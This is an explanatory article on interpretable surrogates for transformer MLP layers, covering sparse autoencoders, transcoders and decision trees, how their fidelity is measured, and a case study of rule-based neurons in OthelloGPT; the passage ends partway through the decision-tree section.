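# Interpretable surrogate models of transformer MLP layers and their fidelity

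## What an MLP layer computes and what it means to replace it

An interpretable surrogate model of an MLP layer is a simpler model that reproduces the layer's computation in a form a person can follow. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, and many papers call the layer a "feed-forward layer" or FFN. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, do much of their computation in these layers, and most of the individual units in them are hard to describe plainly. Researchers have therefore fitted decision trees, equations, written explanations and wide layers with few active units to MLP layers, and measured how well these surrogates match the originals. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms that neural networks learn.

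### The layer and its neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. According to an early report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, both kinds of layer read from the residual stream by taking a linear projection of the current vector, and write to it by adding their result back. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's first vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

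Attention layers move information between tokens. An MLP layer applies the same function to each token's vector separately. For an input vector x, the plain version is

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in expands the vector to a larger hidden width, typically four times the width of the residual stream according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function φ then acts on each hidden number separately, and W_out maps the result back to the original width. In the first transformers, φ was ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A common alternative is GELU(u) = u·Φ(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. GELU has nearly the same shape as ReLU but curves smoothly near zero.

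Each hidden unit is a neuron, and its output from φ is its activation. The layer's output is a sum over neurons. Neuron i's row of W_in determines what switches it on, and its column of W_out is the vector it adds to the output, scaled by its activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the row a key and the column a value. In the 16-layer model they studied, each MLP layer had 4,096 neurons, and a typical input switched on between 10% and 50% of them. They also calculate that, with a residual stream of width d, the attention matrices in one block hold about 4d² parameters and the two MLP matrices hold 8d², or two-thirds of the total.

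Most newer language models use a gated layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, of which SwiGLU became the standard; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Leaving out the bias terms,

MLP(x) = W_out (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish(u) = u·σ(u), with σ the logistic function, is another smoothed ReLU. A neuron's activation is now the product of two separate readings of the input. It can be negative as well as positive, and it has no single threshold. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third (from 3,072 to 2,048 neurons in his experiments) to keep the total constant. The gated models predicted held-out text slightly better. Shazeer offered no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence".

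Many of the largest models divide the MLP layer into many small ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the core design shared by DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Surrogate research has mostly dealt with undivided layers.

A single neuron can be entirely readable. Suppose that a and b are two yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 and 0, and that a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1). There are four cases:

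| a | b | a + b − 1 | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron fires only when both facts are true, so it computes a AND b. A decision tree with two branching points describes it exactly. If a is false, the tree outputs 0; otherwise it outputs b. Trained networks contain neurons of roughly this type. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites one, in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, that detects when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are both occupied.

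### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most neurons are messier. A small language model described in the Transformer Circuits Thread has a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which fire for several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Geva and colleagues had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. The students found recurring patterns for every neuron, 3.6 on average. It is encouraging that people could recognise the patterns, but a faithful description of such a neuron has to list several of them. The count covers only the strongest activations, and weaker ones may follow other patterns.

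The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is French". A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of any further features must overlap with others. This overlap causes few errors when features are rarely active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example that stores two yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, and both are correct unless the two features are on together. If each is independently on 1% of the time, that happens on average once in ten thousand inputs. Shi and colleagues also warn against equating superposition with neurons responding to more than one feature.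 If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons' axes, every neuron responds to both features even though their directions don't overlap.

Superposition can affect computation as well as storage, and here the readable AND neuron meets its limit. Computing the AND of every pair among 100 facts with one neuron per pair takes 4,950 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that far fewer suffice when only a few facts are true at once. In their construction each neuron takes in a random subset of the facts and fires when at least two of them are true. From the standpoint of one particular pair, its input is

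(a + b − 1) + (the sum of the other facts in the subset)

and the second bracket is interference. Averaging all the neurons connected to both a and b recovers a AND b with a small error. The network as a whole computes clean logical facts, yet no neuron stands for any one of them. The result is asymptotic and covers only yes-or-no features, so it shows that a network could work this way. How far real ones do is a separate matter. Still, it gives a reason to expect that rules fitted to neurons one at a time will fit some neurons well and others badly.

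### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions shared among many neurons, one response is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by rebuilding an activation vector from a small number of active units in a much wider layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x may come from the residual stream, from an MLP layer's neurons or from its output. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature (some papers say latent), and the matching column of W_dec is the direction which that feature contributes. Training minimises

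‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which W_dec is the transpose of W_enc, and newer designs control sparsity in other ways. The word "feature" can mean either a property that the network represents or a unit of the SAE, and whether the two match has to be tested empirically. The researcher chooses the number of SAE units, so it is not a count of the network's own features.

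A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the input of an MLP layer and train it to produce that layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

with the loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. In form this is just another plain MLP layer, wider than the original and with few units active on any one token.

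An SAE reconstructs a vector, while a transcoder imitates a function, and this difference matters when tracing how features interact through an MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an SAE feature for Polish surnames before the layer and another feature after it. By intervening on one input, a researcher may find that the surname feature caused the later one to fire. This result doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do, because the path between the two features runs through thousands of neurons whose response depends on the rest of the input. Adding an SAE on either side of the layer doesn't simplify this path. A transcoder replaces it with an approximation, whose fidelity is discussed in a later section.

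### Surrogates and the choices behind them

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to reproduce the outputs or activations of part of a network. The transcoder and the two-step rule for the AND neuron are both surrogates. Studies of surrogates differ in three choices, and readers need to know these choices to interpret a score.

Researchers building a surrogate first choose whether to predict the activation of a single neuron, the activation of a feature from an SAE or transcoder, or the layer's whole output vector. A good prediction for one neuron is weak evidence of how well the surrogate captures the layer, since that neuron may contribute almost nothing. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues on neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error of a 70-million-parameter model by 8%, while removing one from a 6.9-billion-parameter model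 raised it by 0.2%. Predicting the whole output avoids this problem, but the surrogate then has to cover everything the layer does, including the parts that have no simple description.

Building a surrogate also means choosing its inputs. A transcoder takes the real vector that the layer receives, while a decision tree usually takes human-readable facts, such as the squares of a board or the words of a text, which makes it far easier to read. In the Othello study, the main trees predict neurons from the true state of the board, which the researchers' code works out from the moves. The network must derive the board from the moves by itself and hold the result somewhere in its residual stream, and these trees don't show how the neuron gets that information. The same study also tried trees that take the board as represented inside the model, which is closer to what the neuron actually receives.

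Finally, studies differ in whether they put the surrogate back into the network. Dunefsky and colleagues remove an MLP layer, run the transcoder in its place and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. This test catches errors that look small in the layer's output but matter to later layers, and it leaves out errors that don't affect those layers. A tree that predicts only whether a neuron is on or off can't be tested this way unless someone adds a number for W_out to multiply. Replacement also has a practical benefit, because a surrogate accurate enough to replace the layer can run as part of the model, whereas a poorer one must run alongside it and use extra computation, as Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*.

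### Fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

The idea of a readable substitute is much older than the transformer. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a trained classifier. An ordinary tree-building method learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, so fewer examples reach each new branch as the tree grows. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle. Whenever examples run short, it generates new ones that satisfy the conditions on the path so far, labels them with the network's output, and chooses the next split from at least 1,000 cases. It always expands the node with the greatest potential to increase the tree's agreement with the network. Its splits can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which would capture one of Hänni's shared neurons in a single split. A tree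 that tests one fact at a time may need ten tests in a row to establish that at least two of ten facts are true.

Craven and Shavlik distinguished a decision tree's accuracy from its fidelity to the network it is meant to describe. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which the tree agrees with the network, right or wrong. On four datasets, with trees of at most 15 branching points, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The lowest figure came from a DNA task on which the tree was correct 87.6% of the time, so it matched the correct answers slightly more often than it matched the network. This is a defect in a tree used to understand the network, though not in one used only as a classifier.

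The fidelity of an MLP layer's surrogate is how closely its outputs, or the behaviour of the network containing it, match the original (the next section covers the numerical measures). Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires the surrogate to reach its outputs by the same computation as the original. TREPAN did not use the network's internals, so its scores could measure only fidelity.

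Two functions can agree on every tested input and still be different computations, as the AND neuron shows. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the product a × b equals ReLU(a + b − 1) in all four cases, so each is a perfect surrogate for the other on those inputs. They differ on other inputs. At a = b = 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the neuron outputs 0, and at a = 2, b = 0, the product is 0 and the neuron outputs 1. Real neurons receive continuous inputs, and a test set covers only a small fraction of the possible values, so it can miss such differences.

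Shi and colleagues place functional substitution at the fourth level of a six-level scale of claims and mechanistic faithfulness at the sixth. Functional substitution requires that the model keep its behaviour after the replacement. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the account predict how changes it was not fitted to affect both the inside of the network and its output. The predictions must cover the inside because two methods can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but use different steps to produce it.

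Oldfield and colleagues call accurate reconstruction "some evidence" that the new parts together emulate the original, which seems about right. Olah adds a reason for moderate optimism about transcoders in particular. Each transcoder replaces a single layer and has to match that layer's output after one nonlinear step, which leaves far less room for a different method than replacing the whole network would. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. But Olah also constructed a small example in which a transcoder learned a mechanism that the original did not have.

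## How the fidelity of a surrogate is measured

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity by counting how often a tree and a network chose the same class. An MLP layer outputs vectors of real numbers, so its surrogates need other measures. Researchers compare the surrogate's outputs with the layer's, replace the layer with the surrogate and compare the network's predictions before and after, or change something that is important according to the surrogate and check whether the network responds as expected.

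### Match to activations

For a single neuron the usual measure is R², the share of the variance in its activation that the surrogate predicts:

R² = 1 − E[(y − ŷ)²] / E[(y − ȳ)²]

Here y is the neuron's activation, ŷ is the surrogate's prediction, ȳ is the mean activation and E is an average over test tokens. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1. One that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0, and one with larger squared error than that has a negative R².

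A hypothetical neuron has three independent true-or-false inputs, a, b and c, each true half the time. It outputs 4 when all three are true, 2 when only a and b are true, and 0 otherwise. One decision tree splits on a alone, and another splits on a and then on b. Each leaf predicts the mean activation of the cases that reach it.

| Case | Share of cases | Activation | Tree on a | Tree on a, then b |
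|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c true | 1/8 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| only a and b true | 1/8 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| a true, b false | 1/4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| a false | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activation has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 1.9375. The tree that splits only on a has a mean squared error of 1.375, so its R² is 1 − 1.375/1.9375, or about 0.29. Adding the split on b cuts the error to 0.25 and raises R² to about 0.87.

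F1 ignores strength and asks only whether the surrogate gets "on" and "off" right. Precision P is the share of predicted "on" cases in which the neuron really is on. Recall R is the share of the neuron's "on" cases that the surrogate finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The two-split tree has an F1 of 1 because it predicts a positive number exactly when the neuron fires, and its only errors are in how strongly the neuron fires. The tree on a predicts every firing, but half of the firings it predicts don't happen, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

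F1 also depends on the activation cutoff above which a neuron counts as on. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* sets the cutoff at a tenth of the neuron's maximum activation, which would be 0.4 here. If the cutoff were 60% of the maximum, or 2.4, the invented neuron would be on only when all three facts are true. The two-split tree would still predict 3 whenever a and b are true, so its F1 would fall to 0.67.

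Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, is a poor measure for units that rarely fire. If a feature is on for one token in a thousand, a surrogate that always predicts "off" is 99.9% accurate and has an F1 of 0. A surrogate that catches every firing but also predicts "on" for 1% of the other tokens is 99% accurate. In a million tokens, it gives 1,000 true positives and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is about 9%. The problem gets worse when a surrogate has to predict tens of thousands of features at once, as a later section on written explanations describes. Scores that depend mostly on recall have a similar weakness. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to the explanation "fires on every 'stop'", although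 it is far too broad.

For a whole output vector, the counterpart of R² is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

Some papers report 1 − FVU and call it explained variance or, like *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), R². Others scale the error differently. Oldfield and colleagues, for example, divide it by the size of the layer's output. The choice matters if the output has a large constant part. Suppose a number averages 10 and has a variance of 1. Always predicting 10 leaves a mean squared error of 1, which is 100% of the variance but only about 1% of the mean square.

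FVU also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and in some models one direction has nearly all the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score as

FVU = w·FVU₁ + (1 − w)·FVU_rest

where w is the largest direction's share of the variance. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B's residual stream, w is about 0.9989. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance there while missing 33% of the variance in all other directions. Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where w drops from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen w stays at 99.7%. These figures are for the residual stream. Early MLP layers write the massive activations, though, so a surrogate for one of those layers could get a flattering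 FVU for the same reason.

### Match in behaviour

The most common score for a surrogate running in place of the layer is the increase in cross-entropy loss. Over N tokens of text, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(actual next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss increase is the loss with the surrogate minus the loss without it. Perplexity is e^L, and a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting point.

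KL divergence compares the two models' predictions directly:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, where p denotes the original model's probabilities and q denotes those of the model containing the surrogate. Researchers average the result over many positions in a text.

Unlike loss, KL divergence does not depend on which word actually comes next. Suppose the original model gives two candidate words a probability of 0.5 each, and the changed model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the text continues with the first word, the loss falls by 0.59, as if the surrogate had improved the model. If it continues with the second, the loss rises by 1.61. The KL divergence is 0.51 in both cases, which is the average of the two changes in loss. More generally, the expected increase in loss equals the KL divergence when text follows the original's probabilities.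 Real text doesn't follow them exactly, and a surrogate that happens to correct some of the original's mistakes can lower the loss while changing the predictions substantially. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of fidelity.

Task accuracy is easier to understand but coarser. In Othello, a model is accurate on a position with K legal moves if its K most probable moves are all legal. Suppose there are four legal moves and the original model gives each a probability of 0.25. If a surrogate cuts one of them to 0.05 and splits the rest equally among the other three, its accuracy is still perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.23.

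For language models, a common measure is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which the original model and the surrogate rank the same token first. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders in place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports 50% for an 18-layer model, but only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, a filter meant to exclude "boring" tokens. Agreement varies greatly with the choice of text, so these two figures can't be used to rank the surrogates.

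### Causal tests

A surrogate also predicts the effect of changing the input. When all three facts are true, the two-split tree above predicts that making a false will turn the neuron off and that making c false will have no effect. The first prediction is correct, but the second is wrong because the activation falls from 4 to 2. The tree's F1 of 1 does not reveal this error.

Causal tests matter most when inputs tend to occur together. If a neuron responds only to b, and c is true in exactly the same test cases, a tree that splits on c has an R² of 1. Researchers can expose the mistake only by changing c while leaving b alone.

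Many causal tests use ablation, which removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its mean. In Othello, different patterns of pieces can make the same move legal. The Othello researchers zeroed the neurons that their trees linked to one such pattern and measured how far the model's probability for the move fell. As a control, they zeroed the same neurons in positions where a different pattern made the move legal, because a fall in probability could otherwise mean only that the neurons are generally useful.

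Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside a surrogate and the original model, then compared the effects. Their surrogate used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they added correction terms for the remaining errors, so that the surrogate reproduced every activation and output on that prompt exactly. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the gap widened over the following layers. No score computed before the changes could have revealed this difference, because the surrogate still matched the original exactly.

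Fidelity tests can also check whether the parts of a model marked as unnecessary really are. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a small language model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces and trained a function to mark which pieces each token needs. The unmarked pieces should be removable in any combination. An optimiser searched for the most damaging combination, and KL divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The claim that the unmarked pieces don't matter roughly held under the short search but failed under the long one, though the researchers doubt that complete robustness is the right goal.

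Steering is a looser test. Oldfield and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time, had the model continue the words "Let's talk about", and asked two other language models whether the resulting texts shared a theme. A shared theme is evidence that the feature influences the output, but only weak evidence that the surrogate activates the feature for the same reasons as the original layer would.

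An ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components sometimes take over its work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups with a score of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value, where 0.5 is chance. A ranking based on joint removals scored 0.94 to 0.97. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence against a surrogate's account of a component.

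### Baselines

A loss increase of 0.1 may be excellent or nearly worthless. Suppose that a model has a loss of 3.00, which rises to 3.10 with a surrogate in place of one MLP layer. If deleting the layer raises the loss to only 3.12, the surrogate has preserved very little of what the layer contributed. A standard way to express this is the share of loss recovered, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

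(L_zero − L_surrogate) / (L_zero − L_original)

with L_zero the loss after zero ablation. Here it is 0.02/0.12, or 17%. The comparison has real consequences. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, found that a layer rebuilt from written explanations did about as well as a vector of zeros.

The score also depends on what the researchers set to zero. Zeroing an MLP layer's output removes only that layer's contribution, while zeroing the residual stream also removes everything from earlier layers. If zeroing the residual stream raised the loss to 10 in the example above, the same loss increase of 0.1 would count as 98.6% recovered. Gao and colleagues' SAE of 16 million features for GPT-4's residual stream recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's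 computing power.

The share of pretraining compute recovered has been proposed as a more natural measure. By this measure, a small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 corresponded to losing about 18% of the training compute, and an increase to 2.84 corresponded to losing 73%. The measure requires a record of the original model's training, and comparisons between models assume that both used their compute about equally well.

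Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary value, since a component's normal output may be far from zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several alternatives. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output, resample ablation uses its output on a different input, and optimal ablation uses whichever constant gives the lowest loss. Mean ablation is a useful check for a surrogate of an MLP layer, because a surrogate that had learned only the layer's average output could easily beat zero ablation but would only tie with mean ablation. The optimal constant is at least as hard to beat as zero or the mean.

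The choice of replacement values can change a result greatly. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros as the replacement, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The paper's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's score, and zeros remove that effect.

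Activation measures need baselines as well. R² and FVU already compare the surrogate with a constant prediction of the mean, but F1 has no built-in baseline. If a neuron fires in a fraction p of cases, a surrogate that always predicts "on" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.67 for a neuron that is on half the time, 0.4 for the invented neuron and 0.002 for a feature that fires once in a thousand tokens. An F1 of 0.67 therefore only matches the baseline for the first neuron but is far above it for the rare feature.

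### Errors across many layers

Scores for one layer don't carry over to a network in which surrogates replace all the MLP layers. Each surrogate adds its own error and passes on a distorted version of the earlier ones. As a rough model, suppose that every layer adds an error of size e and multiplies the error it receives by g. After n layers the total is

e(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

For 20 layers this comes to about 9e if g is 0.9, 20e if g is 1 and 57e if g is 1.1. The formula leaves out the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Surrogates are trained on the original model's activations, and errors in earlier layers give them inputs unlike any in their training data.

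Bushnaq and colleagues used transcoders to compare replacing one MLP layer with replacing all four in their four-layer model. Replacing one layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, depending on how many features could be active. Four such increases would total 0.52 to 0.76, but replacing all four layers at once raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same point about an image generator that has 32 MLP layers and runs four times per image. For this reason, the paper also compares finished images.

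Training the surrogates together reduces the damage but can make them less faithful to the layers they replace. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained all four transcoders with each one receiving the errors of those before it, the loss increase fell to as little as 0.32. The same transcoders raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original model's clean activations instead. A faithful copy of each layer should do at least as well on clean inputs. These transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors, so the whole network scored well even though they were poor copies of its layers.

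### Why reconstruction error and KL divergence come apart

FVU treats an error of a given size the same way in every direction, but later layers are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. Suppose that a layer outputs two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and that the rest of the network chooses between two words by computing 10·y₁ and ignoring y₂. At y₁ = 0, both words have a probability of 0.5. A surrogate that gets y₂ wrong by 1 has a squared error of 1 and a KL divergence of 0. A surrogate that gets y₁ wrong by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04, which is 25 times smaller, but it changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, giving a KL divergence of 0.43.

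This happens in real models. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on the network's final output. When both kinds increased the network's loss by similar amounts, those trained on the final output reproduced the directions of the original activations much less well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a similar result in Gemma 3, which a later section describes.

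An average R² over neurons can differ from the layer's score because it counts every neuron equally, while the layer's output depends more on neurons with long output vectors and large activations. Errors in different neurons can also cancel or reinforce one another.

Averages hide rare failures too. A mean KL divergence of 0.01 could come from a tiny change at every token or from a divergence of 10 at one token in a thousand. For some surrogates, certified bounds address this problem by limiting the error for every input in a stated range (see the section on inputs unlike the training data).

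Still, the measures are often correlated. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between squared error and KL divergence when they varied the size of their SAEs and kept the number of active features fixed, but it did not always hold when they changed that number after training. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B into a part that is a linear function of the input and a part that isn't, and reports that both raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. Reconstruction error is thus a reasonable guide for comparing surrogates of the same design, but much less reliable when the designs or training targets differ.

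## Decision trees fitted to the neurons of an Othello model

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* applied most of these measures to small decision trees fitted to the MLP neurons of OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A board game suits this experiment because a short program can compute every fact about the board that a neuron might depend on. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. This is a strong result for such simple surrogates, but the tests of what the trees can replace are narrower than a reader might assume from it.

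### OthelloGPT and its board state

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, starting from four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if the square is empty and the new disc encloses a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player without a legal move passes, and a game has at most 60 moves.

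OthelloGPT has eight layers, a residual stream of width 512 and about 25 million parameters. Each of its 60 tokens represents a square where a player can move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the board or the rules. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The model comes close to this. Cao and colleagues found that the probability of an illegal move stays at about 7% or less and is highest near the end of the game.

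Researchers look for the board inside the model with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only weighted sums, so if it works, the property corresponds to directions in the residual stream. Li and colleagues, who trained OthelloGPT, trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were only about 75% accurate, while nonlinear ones were about 98% accurate. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got linear probes to work by changing the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Accuracy then rose from 90.9% at layer 0 to 99.6% at layer 6, with the layers numbered from 0 to 7. The labels matter because a disc is black if it is mine on black's turn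 or yours on white's turn, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "black's turn" can express this.

Part of the board is easy to guess, since a disc often keeps the colour it started with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore calculated how accurate a probe could be without any information about flips. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty recovered 92% of the accuracy that tracking flips can add. The linear probe for black and white scored below the no-flips baseline.

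The model also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. The model seems to have no second copy of the board. When *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* removed the probe directions after layer 5 and trained new probes on what remained, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes. Facts about the board are therefore sensible inputs for a surrogate of an OthelloGPT neuron.

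### Rules that researchers found by hand

An ordinary program would update the board after each move, with each update depending on the previous one. OthelloGPT has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must use another method. In 2024 a group of researchers, two of whom later worked on the decision trees, tried to identify that method.

They began with a single position, described in the project's note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. After a move, the model's representation of square C4 goes from undecided at layer 0 to "yours" at layer 1. (Squares have a letter from A to H and a number from 0 to 7.) One of the largest contributions to this change came from neuron 421 of layer 1 (L1N421), which the first section described as detecting a move to A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a reasonable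 heuristic because a disc on A4 often captures the discs next to it in that line, but it can be wrong because the move may have captured discs in a different direction instead.

The neuron, L1N421, makes the mistakes one would expect from such a guess. In 13 of 50 games, B4 or C4 did not become "yours" after a move to A4. In six of the 13, one of the squares was empty, and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of them held a "mine" disc, and the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected the error, in some games not until layer 4. According to the note, when B4 is empty, L1N421 is suppressed by another neuron, L0N377, which fires if nobody has yet moved to B4. Together, these effects account for only 20–25% of the change in C4's representation in the original position.

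The group's best guess was that OthelloGPT works out the board by adding up many local rules of this sort, which they called a bag of heuristics. They could not rule out that it also runs a more compact algorithm.

The rules for legal moves are cleaner. For example, a move to C0 is legal if C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine, because the move would enclose D1. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. The group treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and compared it with the patterns in 60,000 positions. They found 610 neurons that each detected, with an F1 above 0.99, a set of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, or 90.6% with an F1 cutoff of 0.9.

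Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron is essential. In layer 7, ablation instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%. The neurons there suppress legal moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities among them. The group also noticed neurons that depend mainly on how many moves the players have made.

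### How the trees learn from board positions

Matching neurons to a list of patterns requires researchers to guess the patterns in advance. A decision tree needs only a list of input facts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* used 320 of them, all yes-or-no:

- for each of the 64 squares, whether it is mine, whether it is yours and whether it is empty (192 facts)
- for each square, whether the latest move was there (64)
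- for each square, whether the latest move flipped the disc on it (64)

The input features do not include the number of moves so far, so a tree for a neuron that tracks the stage of the game would have to derive it from which squares are full.

For each neuron, the training data are a large table with one row for every position in 6,000 games. A row holds the 320 facts and the neuron's activation. Fitting a regression tree means dividing the rows into groups within which the activation varies as little as possible. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, give the criterion used by CART (classification and regression trees), the standard method. It tries every available fact and chooses the one with the largest value of

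p·Var − p_yes·Var_yes − p_no·Var_no

Here p is the share of all rows that belong to the current group, and Var is the variance of the activation within it. The other terms are the same quantities for the two groups that the split would create. The method then repeats the search inside each new group. Each final group, or leaf, predicts the average activation of its training rows.

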